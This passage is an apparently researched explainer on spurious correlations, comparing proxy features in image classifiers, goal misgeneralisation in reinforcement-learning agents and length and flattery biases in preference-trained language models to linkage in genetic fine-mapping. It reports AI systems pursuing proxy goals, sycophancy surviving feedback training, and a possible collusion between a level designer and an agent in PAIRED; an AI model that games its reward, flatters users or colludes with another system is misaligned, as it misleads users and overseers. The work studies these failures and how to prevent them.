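All three networks could recognise the birds about equally well, but the stronger the correlation between bird and background in training, the more a conflicting background overrode the bird. The network's score for a photo was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The fine-mapping equation has the same form, with one term for the cause and one for the marker. Ordinary training had produced a good measure of the causal feature but given too much weight to the proxy.

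The last row is consistent with the rule that data with an r² of 1 cannot separate a cause from a proxy. The network had already learned features of birds and backgrounds from ImageNet, where the correlation was different. Nothing in the training photos favoured dropping either feature, so the network kept both. Separating them required new information, either from the grey backgrounds or from the balanced photos used to refit the last layer.

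Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained from scratch, using the Dominoes datasets. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify in the bottom half, and the bottom half determines the label. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% in the worst group. After the last layer was refitted on balanced data, they could classify the bottom half accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but less accurately if it was a photo of a car or truck. When the halves disagreed in even 1% of the training images, refitting brought accuracy close to the best achievable on every version.

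The method has other limits. In *ImageNet* tests where an object's shape and texture pointed to different classes, an ordinary network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy in the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to proxies.

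### Coloured MNIST

MNIST is a large collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into a test of whether a learner can discard a proxy that nobody has labelled. They built each example in three steps:

1. Give the image a provisional label of 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
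3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be right 75% of the time in any environment, while one that uses only colour is right 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test.

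These correlations differ from those in LD. The r² between shape and colour is only 0.09 in one training environment and 0.16 in the other, so the two features are easy to tell apart. Shape has a correlation of 0.5 with the label. If colour were a marker for shape, its correlation with the label would be 0.5 times r, or at most 0.2. It is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, because colour depends on the final label and so contains information about the random flips in step 2 that shape does not.

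Coloured MNIST is therefore closer to the skin-cancer classifier and its ink marks than to a genetic marker beside a known cause. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so a learner that uses colour has not confused it with shape, and more data from those environments would only confirm that colour is the better predictor. Genetics has no exact counterpart, because a trait cannot change the genotype a person inherited.

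*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) calls this original version "anti-causal" and adds several others. In one, the correlation comes from selecting which images to include, and the relation between an image and its label is the same in every environment. This version is much closer to LD. With enough varied data, ordinary training should find the right rule, since colour adds no information about the label once the shape is known.

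### Invariant risk minimisation

The colour correlation differs between the two training environments, whereas the relation between shape and label does not. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to use this difference. It looks for a representation of the image, Φ, such that one classifier w on top of it is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each environment e

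Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w.

This excludes colour. Suppose the two labels are coded as +1 and −1 and the loss is squared error, so that the best prediction is the average label. If Φ keeps only colour, the best prediction for a red digit is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. If Φ keeps only shape, the best prediction for a high digit is 0.5 in both. Keeping both features also fails, because the best prediction for a given combination still depends on the environment. Cross-ancestry fine-mapping uses the same idea.

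The full problem is hard to solve, because checking each candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used a simpler version, IRMv1, which fixes the classifier at w = 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty (in the fine-mapping section, λ is the expected z-score). The table gives the results on Coloured MNIST.

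| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of a network trained without colour, although no one had specified that colour was the proxy. The method did require a record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the common practice of shuffling data from different sources together destroys this information.

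### How many environments it takes

Two environments were enough to reveal a single proxy whose correlation changed, but photographs contain many possible proxies. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model with invariant features, which have the same relation to the label in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the method rather than sampling error.

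If the image is a linear function of invariant and environmental features, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features when the number of environments, E, is larger than the number of environmental dimensions, dₑ. When E ≤ dₑ, its solution relies partly on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only environmental features has a lower training loss than the best invariant one. Colour in Coloured MNIST is roughly one environmental dimension, so IRM's success there with two environments is consistent with this result, although images of digits are not a linear function of such simple features.

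Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a related result for linear regression. Their theorem requires at least d − k + d/k sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of inputs and k is the rank of the representation (the number of independent dimensions it keeps). For ten inputs, that is 7 environments if the representation keeps five dimensions and 19 if it keeps one.

Geneticists seem to manage with far fewer populations, partly because they test named variants, so one more population with different LD can rule out many markers at once. IRM has to construct its features, and with too few environments it can combine several proxies into one feature whose relation to the label happens to be the same in every environment.

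In the non-linear case, which includes neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that more environments help only if they cover roughly the range that the test data will come from. Otherwise, there is a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant one on the training data. On sufficiently different data, this predictor does no better than one produced by ordinary training, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations reverse. They did not prove that training will find such a predictor.

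Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a simpler failure. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two binary inputs, shape and colour, and lowered the label noise to 10%. Colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives half the squared-error loss, so always predicting zero scores 0.5. "Simplified IRM" requires the slope to be exactly zero, and IRMv1 approximates this requirement.

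| Method | Loss in training environments | Loss in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified method does worse than ordinary training. Its solution predicts 0.96 when shape and colour both point to +1, and 0.29 when only shape does, so it uses colour. It still passes the slope test in both environments.

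More environments of this kind would not help. For any fixed predictor, the slope is a linear function of how often colour disagrees with the label, so if it is zero at 20% and 25%, it is zero at every rate, including 90%. Kamath and colleagues therefore found that the method can fail even with infinitely many training environments. They also found IRM to be very fragile with finite samples, because a predictor that is invariant in the population rarely appears exactly invariant in the data.

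*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) computes a probability for each possible set of invariant features instead of returning one answer. In its synthetic examples with two features, data from two environments leave two candidates, the first feature alone and both together, and adding a third environment leaves only one. Like a credible set, the output shows when the data cannot yet distinguish between candidates. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) shows that finding an invariant solution is computationally hard even in linear models, because any method that always found one could also be used to solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The paper also offers an efficient method that works under additional assumptions.

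### Easy features

In fine-mapping, the evidence for a variant depends on how well it accounts for the trait, not on how easy its pattern is to detect, because all columns of the genotype table are equally simple to read. For a network, however, a patch of blue is much easier to detect than the shape of a beak.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured how much this matters when r² is 1. They trained networks on two-part images in the style of Dominoes, in which both halves predicted the label perfectly. They then blanked out the half they called the proxy and tested whether the network could classify the images from the other half. They measured difficulty by *prediction depth*, the number of layers a network needs before its classification of an image settles. It averaged 2.2 for handwritten digits, 3.9 for clothing, 5 for Japanese characters and 6.8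 for photos of planes and cars.

| Causal half | Accuracy when the proxy was harder (planes and cars) | Accuracy when the proxy was easier |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 98.95% | 50.75% (proxy: digits) |
| Japanese characters | 98.30% | 50.48% (proxy: digits) |
| Digits | 99.5% | 68.78% (proxy: mainly a white patch) |

Guessing would give 50%. The networks used the easier half almost exclusively, except in the last case, where results varied widely between runs. Nothing in the training images distinguished the "causal" half from the "proxy" half, so the networks did well only when the researchers had called the easier half "causal".

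With equal priors, fine-mapping would give each half a posterior inclusion probability of 0.5. To reproduce the networks' behaviour, a geneticist would have to give easily detected features a much higher prior. Geneticists have evidence for the unequal priors they sometimes use, but being easy to detect does not make a feature more likely to determine the label.

How easily a network learns a proxy also depends on the network's design. In another of Murali and colleagues' examples, a white patch appears in the bottom left corner of images of even digits and the bottom right corner of images of odd ones. A standard network learns to use the patch's position, but the proxy is harmless for a network that processes pieces of the image without regard to where they are, because that network cannot use position.

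An r² of 1 is an extreme case, in which the data can't distinguish the proxy from the cause. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied what happens when the proxy is less predictive than the cause. Their inputs were strings of +1s and −1s. In one set-up, the label was the product of ten of these values and the proxy was the product of four others. The proxy matched the label 90% of the time, so r² between the two features was 0.64. Products of more values are harder for a network to learn, so the proxy was easier to learn than the cause. Every batch of training data was new, so the length of training also measures how much data the network needed.

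The networks learned the easy proxy first, although it matched the label only 90% of the time and the causal feature always matched it. The simpler the proxy, the longer the networks took to learn the causal feature. Even a proxy almost as complex as the causal feature slowed them down. A stronger correlation had little effect on training time up to a certain point, after which training time rose abruptly. Even when the proxy matched the label 99% of the time (r² = 0.96), the networks eventually learned the causal feature perfectly.

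As the statistics of LD would predict, the networks could separate the two features when r² was below 1, but they needed far more data as r² approached 1. In ordinary regression, the correlation multiplies the amount of data needed by 1/(1 − r²), regardless of how simple the proxy is. But when data is limited, a simple proxy can prevent a network from learning the causal feature well, even at an r² that would cause little trouble in fine-mapping.

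Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of neurons came to represent the proxy and the causal feature. The proxy's neurons continued to represent the proxy after the network had learned the causal feature. Retraining the last layer works mainly by reducing the weights on the proxy's neurons, which supports Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation.

They also identified a weakness in methods such as Just Train Twice, which assume that a network learns the proxy before it starts on the causal feature. When both features consisted of a series of increasingly difficult steps, the networks learned them at the same time. The mistakes of a network stopped early then don't reliably identify the examples that distinguish the proxy from the causal feature, and such methods can fail completely.

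### A formula for the weight on a proxy

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, calculated how much a model relies on proxies in a case simple enough to solve exactly. The label is a weighted sum of causal features plus noise, and the proxies are correlated with the causal features but do not affect the label. The model is ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty discourages large weights, as regularisation does in neural networks.

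Their measure of reliance, C, comes from a thought experiment. Keep the background of a picture of a boat, replace the boat with a random object, and see whether the model's output still varies with the original label. If it does, the model is using the background. For large samples with many features, C is close to

C = θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ

where τ is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ]

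In these formulas, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and θ holds their true weights, which are zero for proxies. I is the identity matrix, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and n is the number of examples. P keeps the entries that belong to proxies and sets the rest to zero. The product θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹ gives the weights the model typically learns, and Σθ gives each feature's covariance with the label. C is therefore the sum over proxies of learned weight times covariance with the label. The effective strength of the penalty is τ, which is larger than λ because the sample is finite.

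Suppose there is one causal feature and one proxy, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation r is positive. The algebra then reduces to

weight on proxy / weight on cause = rτ / (1 − r² + τ)

The table gives this ratio for several values.

| r² | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 2% | 17% | 59% |
| 0.75 (as in Waterbirds) | 3% | 25% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 47% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
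| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without a penalty on the weights, the proxy's expected weight is zero at any r² below 1, as in ordinary regression. With a penalty, the model shares the weight between correlated features, because two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large weight. Sharing was safer for a polygenic score whose causal variants nobody could identify, but in an image classifier it makes the model depend on a proxy that the data could have ruled out.

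Sagawa and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern in a much more complicated model. When they greatly increased the penalty on large weights in ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell by less than two points. The same penalty improved worst-group accuracy under group DRO, which prevents the network from sacrificing accuracy on small groups to do better on large ones.

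The formula also explains part of the effect of simplicity. Bombari and Mondelli call a proxy simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as when many background pixels turn blue together. The variance along its main direction is then large, so a small weight has a large effect on the output and incurs little penalty. In the two-feature example, if r² is 1 and the proxy has four times the variance of the cause, it has four times the influence on the prediction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Murali and colleagues' networks made almost no use of the harder feature.

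Developers usually choose the penalty λ that gives the lowest error on held-out data from the same source as the training set. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, under conditions that hold when there are many more examples than features, this λ falls in a range where C is positive and still rising with λ. The proxy helps predict data from that source, so tuning a model this way makes it rely on the proxy.

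Removing the penalty does not stop a large network from relying on the proxy. Bombari and Mondelli analysed a network with a fixed random first layer and far more parameters than examples. Even with λ = 0, it makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with a positive penalty, whose size depends on the network's non-linearity. In their simulation with 2,000 examples and 800 features, this built-in penalty was about 0.05. They also trained all the layers of a small network on coloured digits and on photos of boats and trucks, and it too relied on the proxy when λ was close to zero. The built-in penalty is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so a larger sample from the same source reduces the reliance on the proxy if r² is below 1.

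## Game-playing agents that pursue a place instead of an object

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by acting, for example by playing a video game. Training uses reward in place of labels and makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Agents earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so "reach the coin" and "go to the end" brought the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

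Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The difference matters for safety because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a less capable one.

In training, the coin was always at the end of the level (r² = 1), so pursuing either earned the same reward. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin much less often, and larger shares helped more.

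"Go to the end" also covers two proxies, because an agent might be heading for the wall or simply moving right. A test with a permeable wall separated them. Agents reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time they went through it and kept moving right. But the agent's *critic*, which predicts future reward, gave its highest value just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its predictions. Two parts of one system had therefore learned different proxies from the same games. A credible set for the cause of the reward would have had to include the coin, the wall and the direction of movement.

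It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn when several are in perfect LD. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that 108 agents trained to find coloured shapes mostly followed shape instead.

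Brown and Young also trained agents to pursue one object and then another, and found that the agents still valued features of the first object afterwards. The second set of mazes contained only the new object, so the agents never had to choose between the two, and nothing in that stage penalised the old goal.

### Distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies what happens when distinguishing examples are much rarer than 2% and whether a training program can find them by itself. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

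A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *return* is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than a chosen amount, C. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. Goal misgeneralisation is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

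We can convert α into r² by treating each square of the maze as an example with two features: whether it contains the cheese and whether it is the corner. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in a fraction 1 − α of levels, and is equally likely to be on any square in the other levels. Ignoring walls, the correlation between the two features is exactly 1 − α, by the mixing rule for replacing part of a dataset. So r² is (1 − α)², which is 0.81 when α is 10%, 0.98 when it is 1% and 0.998 when it is 0.1%.

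### Why a near-optimal agent can pursue the proxy

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the average return over the training levels. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

By their Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy in every level, and its average return in deployment is more than βC below the best possible.

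For example, suppose the best possible return is 0.9 in every level, α is 1% and ε is 0.02. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets 0.9 in 99% of training levels and, at worst, 0 in the other 1%. Its average return is then 0.891, which counts as near-optimal because it is within 0.02 of the best. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, its average return falls to 0.

The proof uses the same arithmetic. The proxy-seeking policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. Conversely, a policy within the tolerance can lose an average of at most ε/α on the distinguishing levels in training. With α at 10% and ε still at 0.02, that limit is 0.2, which rules out a mouse that loses 0.9 on such levels.

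Theorem 1 shows that a proxy-seeking policy can pass as near-optimal, but not that training will find one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a reason why it might. They analyse an idealised Bayesian learner that weighs a policy's *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible return, against its complexity. The learner prefers a simpler policy with higher regret until the number of games played, n, satisfies

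n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

The regret of the corner-seeking policy is proportional to α, so the switch comes later when distinguishing levels are rarer. Suppose the difference in complexity is 10 and the corner-seeking mouse gets 0 instead of 1 in each distinguishing level. The switch then comes after about 9,100 games if α is 1%, and about 117,000 if α is 0.1%. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that, for this reason, training may favour a simple, misaligned solution over a complex, intended one.

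Elliott and colleagues also trained agents in a version of the cheese maze without inner walls, using a different training algorithm. In one run the cheese was in the corner in only about a third of games and anywhere in the rest. Early in training, the agent still moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and later to go straight to the cheese. This fits the theory, although nobody has worked out how closely ordinary training resembles the idealised learner. The study shares an author with Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper, so it is not a fully independent replication.

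### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective, *minimax regret*, which means choosing the policy whose highest expected regret over all the available levels is as low as possible. This is like a game against an adversary that looks at the policy and picks the levels where its regret is highest.

By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best average return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. The bound doesn't depend on the training share α. In the numerical example, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.9 in a distinguishing level, far above the tolerance of 0.02,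 so minimax regret rules it out however rare such levels are.

If the adversary is imperfect and picks levels whose regret is within 0.05 of the worst case, the guarantee weakens from 0.02 to 0.07.

The guarantee can weaken much more if the agent sees only part of the level. Suppose two levels look identical but require opposite actions, and the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve on them is 0.5. The agent could then have a regret of 0.5 in the cheese levels too without raising its worst case. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training stagnates in this situation because the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall. The paper's refined objective lets the agent continue to improve on the other levels.

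A simpler adversary would pick the levels with the lowest return, but this would favour unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it, for most values of α, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's collection had cheese the mouse could not reach. The agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so an adversary that seeks high regret gains nothing by choosing it.

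### How the adversary finds distinguishing levels

In practice, the adversary is a program that keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. It generates random levels, lets the agent play them, estimates the regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent then trains on levels from the collection.

If the agent always goes to the corner, its regret is near zero in levels where the cheese is in the corner and high in most others. The high-regret levels therefore accumulate in the collection, even though the program contains no definition of a corner and nobody has labelled which levels distinguish the corner from the cheese. Once the agent learns to go to the cheese, its regret in those levels falls and other levels replace them. Group DRO, by contrast, needs someone to define the groups first.

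Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods:

- **Domain randomisation**, the ordinary method, draws levels from a fixed mix with a share α of distinguishing ones.
- **Robust prioritised level replay (PLR)** draws from the same mix but trains only on the high-regret levels in its collection.
- **ACCEL** also makes small random changes to levels in its collection and keeps the results if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level that the program had already found.

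The experiments used PLR and ACCEL with two measures of regret. One calculates the best possible return exactly, for example from the shortest path to the cheese. The other estimates it as the highest return the agent has achieved in that level, which is more realistic for tasks that nobody can solve exactly.

### Results in three mazes

In the first environment, Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is a place. In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy is a dish that usually shares a square with the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that collects every key wastes time.

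The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate α at which each method generalised correctly.

| Environment | Domain randomisation | ACCEL with exact regret | Other regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 10% | 0.001%, the lowest share tested | 1% or lower |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | 0.001% | mostly below 1% |
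| Keys and Chests | 10% | 0.001% | mixed; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation |

Below these thresholds, the agents trained by domain randomisation still did well on non-distinguishing levels but pursued the proxy on the others, so they had not simply failed to learn the game. For Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training succeeded at an r² of 0.81 and failed at 0.98. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

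The result at 0.001% is striking because a run in the cheese environments would have generated only about 16 distinguishing levels. Each run used 200 million steps, enough for about 1.6 million freshly generated levels. ACCEL could create more distinguishing levels by editing the ones it found, whereas PLR can only replay them. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

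Longer training helped domain randomisation a little, as Theorem 1 would suggest if more training lowers ε. In Cheese on a Dish at an α of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match the results of most regret-based methods at 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because the program also has to play levels to estimate their regret.

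As with image classifiers, both r² and how easily the agent could detect the proxy mattered. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish in six layers and the cheese in only one. When the dish also had one layer, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at low α. Adding dish layers made domain randomisation much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The adversary still found the distinguishing levels at about the same rate, because the agent's regret in a level doesn't depend on why it failed.

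The kind of distinguishing level also mattered. In another experiment, these levels placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner, which separated it from the exact corner but not from the general area. Agents trained with domain randomisation did badly for every size of region, while those trained with regret-based methods sometimes learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues had similarly found that when they enlarged the region that could contain the cheese, their agent relied on location until the region was quite large.

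### When regret estimates are wrong

The failure in Keys and Chests came from underestimating the best possible return. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level, but it spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. The estimated best return is then 1, and the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is about 2, so the adversary discards a level that would have corrected the agent. ACCEL did worse than PLR here, apparently because it had more freedom to choose levels, which let the bad estimates distort its choices more.

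Later work suggests that this is a general problem. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that current regret estimates are not good enough to identify the hardest levels or to train programs that generate them. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare, and instead uses "learnability", a measure that depends on how often the agent succeeds. Learnability usually favours levels that the agent solves about half the time, so it could overlook a level that a proxy-seeking agent almost never solves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability.

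Another option is to train a second agent and use its return as the estimate of the best possible return. An early method called PAIRED does this, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that its level designer has an incentive to help the second agent succeed. The designer and the second agent might collude, and the difference between the two agents' returns would then be a poor measure of regret.

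### What the method assumes

The developers don't need to know what the proxy is, but they must be able to generate distinguishing levels. When α was zero, the main version of ACCEL failed because it had no such levels to copy. A version whose edits could move the cheese anywhere succeeded even at zero, with either measure of regret. Those edits served the same purpose as the genome editing at *FTO*, but somebody had to make the cheese's position editable. Theorem 2 also covers only the levels available to the adversary, so it guarantees nothing about situations that the simulator cannot produce.

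The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases. Searching for high regret could make this worse. If a glitch rewards the wrong behaviour in one level in 100,000, an agent that behaves as intended has high regret there, and the adversary will keep selecting that level.

Low regret is not the same as safety, either. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) that regret, which compares an agent's performance with the best possible, cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a catastrophic one. They propose comparing the agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it.

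If developers cannot generate distinguishing levels, they may still be able to inspect what the agent has learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree solved that level, but its tests showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. The deep networks in the other experiments don't have rules that can be read this way.

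## Language models trained on preferences: length, flattery and tied pairs

In the maze and CoinRun experiments, a program computed the reward. No program can reliably score an essay or a piece of advice, so developers train language models on judgements. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The causal features are those that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance, and the proxies are other features that winning answers tend to share, such as length and flattery. Flattery, or *sycophancy*, means agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

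### Learning from pairs of answers

The older method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to score winners above losers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For a prompt x with a winning answer w and a losing answer l, the loss is

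loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x))])

Here π(w|x) is the probability that the model gives to answer w, π₀ is the same probability before this training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The quantity inside σ is the *margin*. Training increases it by raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the loss falls as the margin grows. The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting point (unrelated to the β of earlier sections).

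*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this loss affects proxies in a simplified model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. In this model, DPO is logistic regression on the differences in features between the winning and losing answers. Training a reward model is the same calculation with β = 1 and starting weights of zero, so the results cover both methods. RLHF has a second step that favours the highest-scoring answers, which can magnify the effect of a small weight on a proxy.

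### Length, flattery and where the answers come from

Several studies have found proxies in preference training. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reward models favoured longer answers that were no more helpful, and in which sycophancy persisted in models trained on human feedback. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* also lists an agreeable tone as a proxy. Using AI judges, as developers often do, does not solve the problem, because length and formatting affect their judgements too.

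Length is easier to measure than flattery. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset of answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge. The longer answer won in 55% of pairs. They then tried a cheaper method that needs no judge. It takes both answers from one pair of related models and always treats the larger model's answer as the winner. The winner was longer in about 82% of pairs from the Qwen 3 family and 87% of those from a Gemma 2 pair.

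If the two models write their answers independently, a simple formula gives the accuracy of guessing the winner from one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the answer has bullet points:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two models' answers that have the feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, bullet points alone identify the winner 75% of the time. As with confounding by population structure in genetics, collecting more data in the same way does not help, because a larger dataset from the same two models has the same stylistic differences.

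In pairs from a third family, OLMo 2, formatting predicted the winner well, but length did not. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as bold type and hash signs in answers to school mathematics problems. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation of winners from losers, it scored 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair that they chose as an extreme case.

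Models trained on single-pair data learned to rank the training pairs much more accurately than models trained on the original dataset, but improved less on benchmarks. For one small OLMo 2 model, the original data raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points on average. This suggests that the models trained on single-pair data learned to recognise the larger model's style. The evidence is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain.

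Increasing the number of models that wrote answers to nine, still without a judge, improved the average gain for three of the four trained models. For Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The gains remained well below those from the judged dataset. Using more models can't remove a proxy that is correlated with quality across all of them. If better models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the winner.

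### Two routes to a proxy's weight

Suppose there is one causal feature, quality, and one proxy, length. For each pair, take the winner's value minus the loser's, and rescale each feature so that the average squared difference is 1. Let μc and μs be the average differences in quality and length, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. It is close to the ordinary correlation when the averages are small. Moya and colleagues assume that training changes the model only slightly, so that margins stay small and a straight line can stand in for σ. Training then stops changing the weights when

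(weight on quality) + ρ × (weight on length) = 2μc/β

ρ × (weight on quality) + (weight on length) = 2μs/β

where the weights are changes from the starting model. Solving for the proxy gives

weight on length = (2/β) × (μs − ρμc)/(1 − ρ²)

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the numerator, μs, *mean spurious bias*. A proxy gains weight if winners have more of it than losers on average. The second term, ρμc, is *correlation leakage*, through which a proxy correlated with quality can gain weight even if winners and losers have the same average amount of it.

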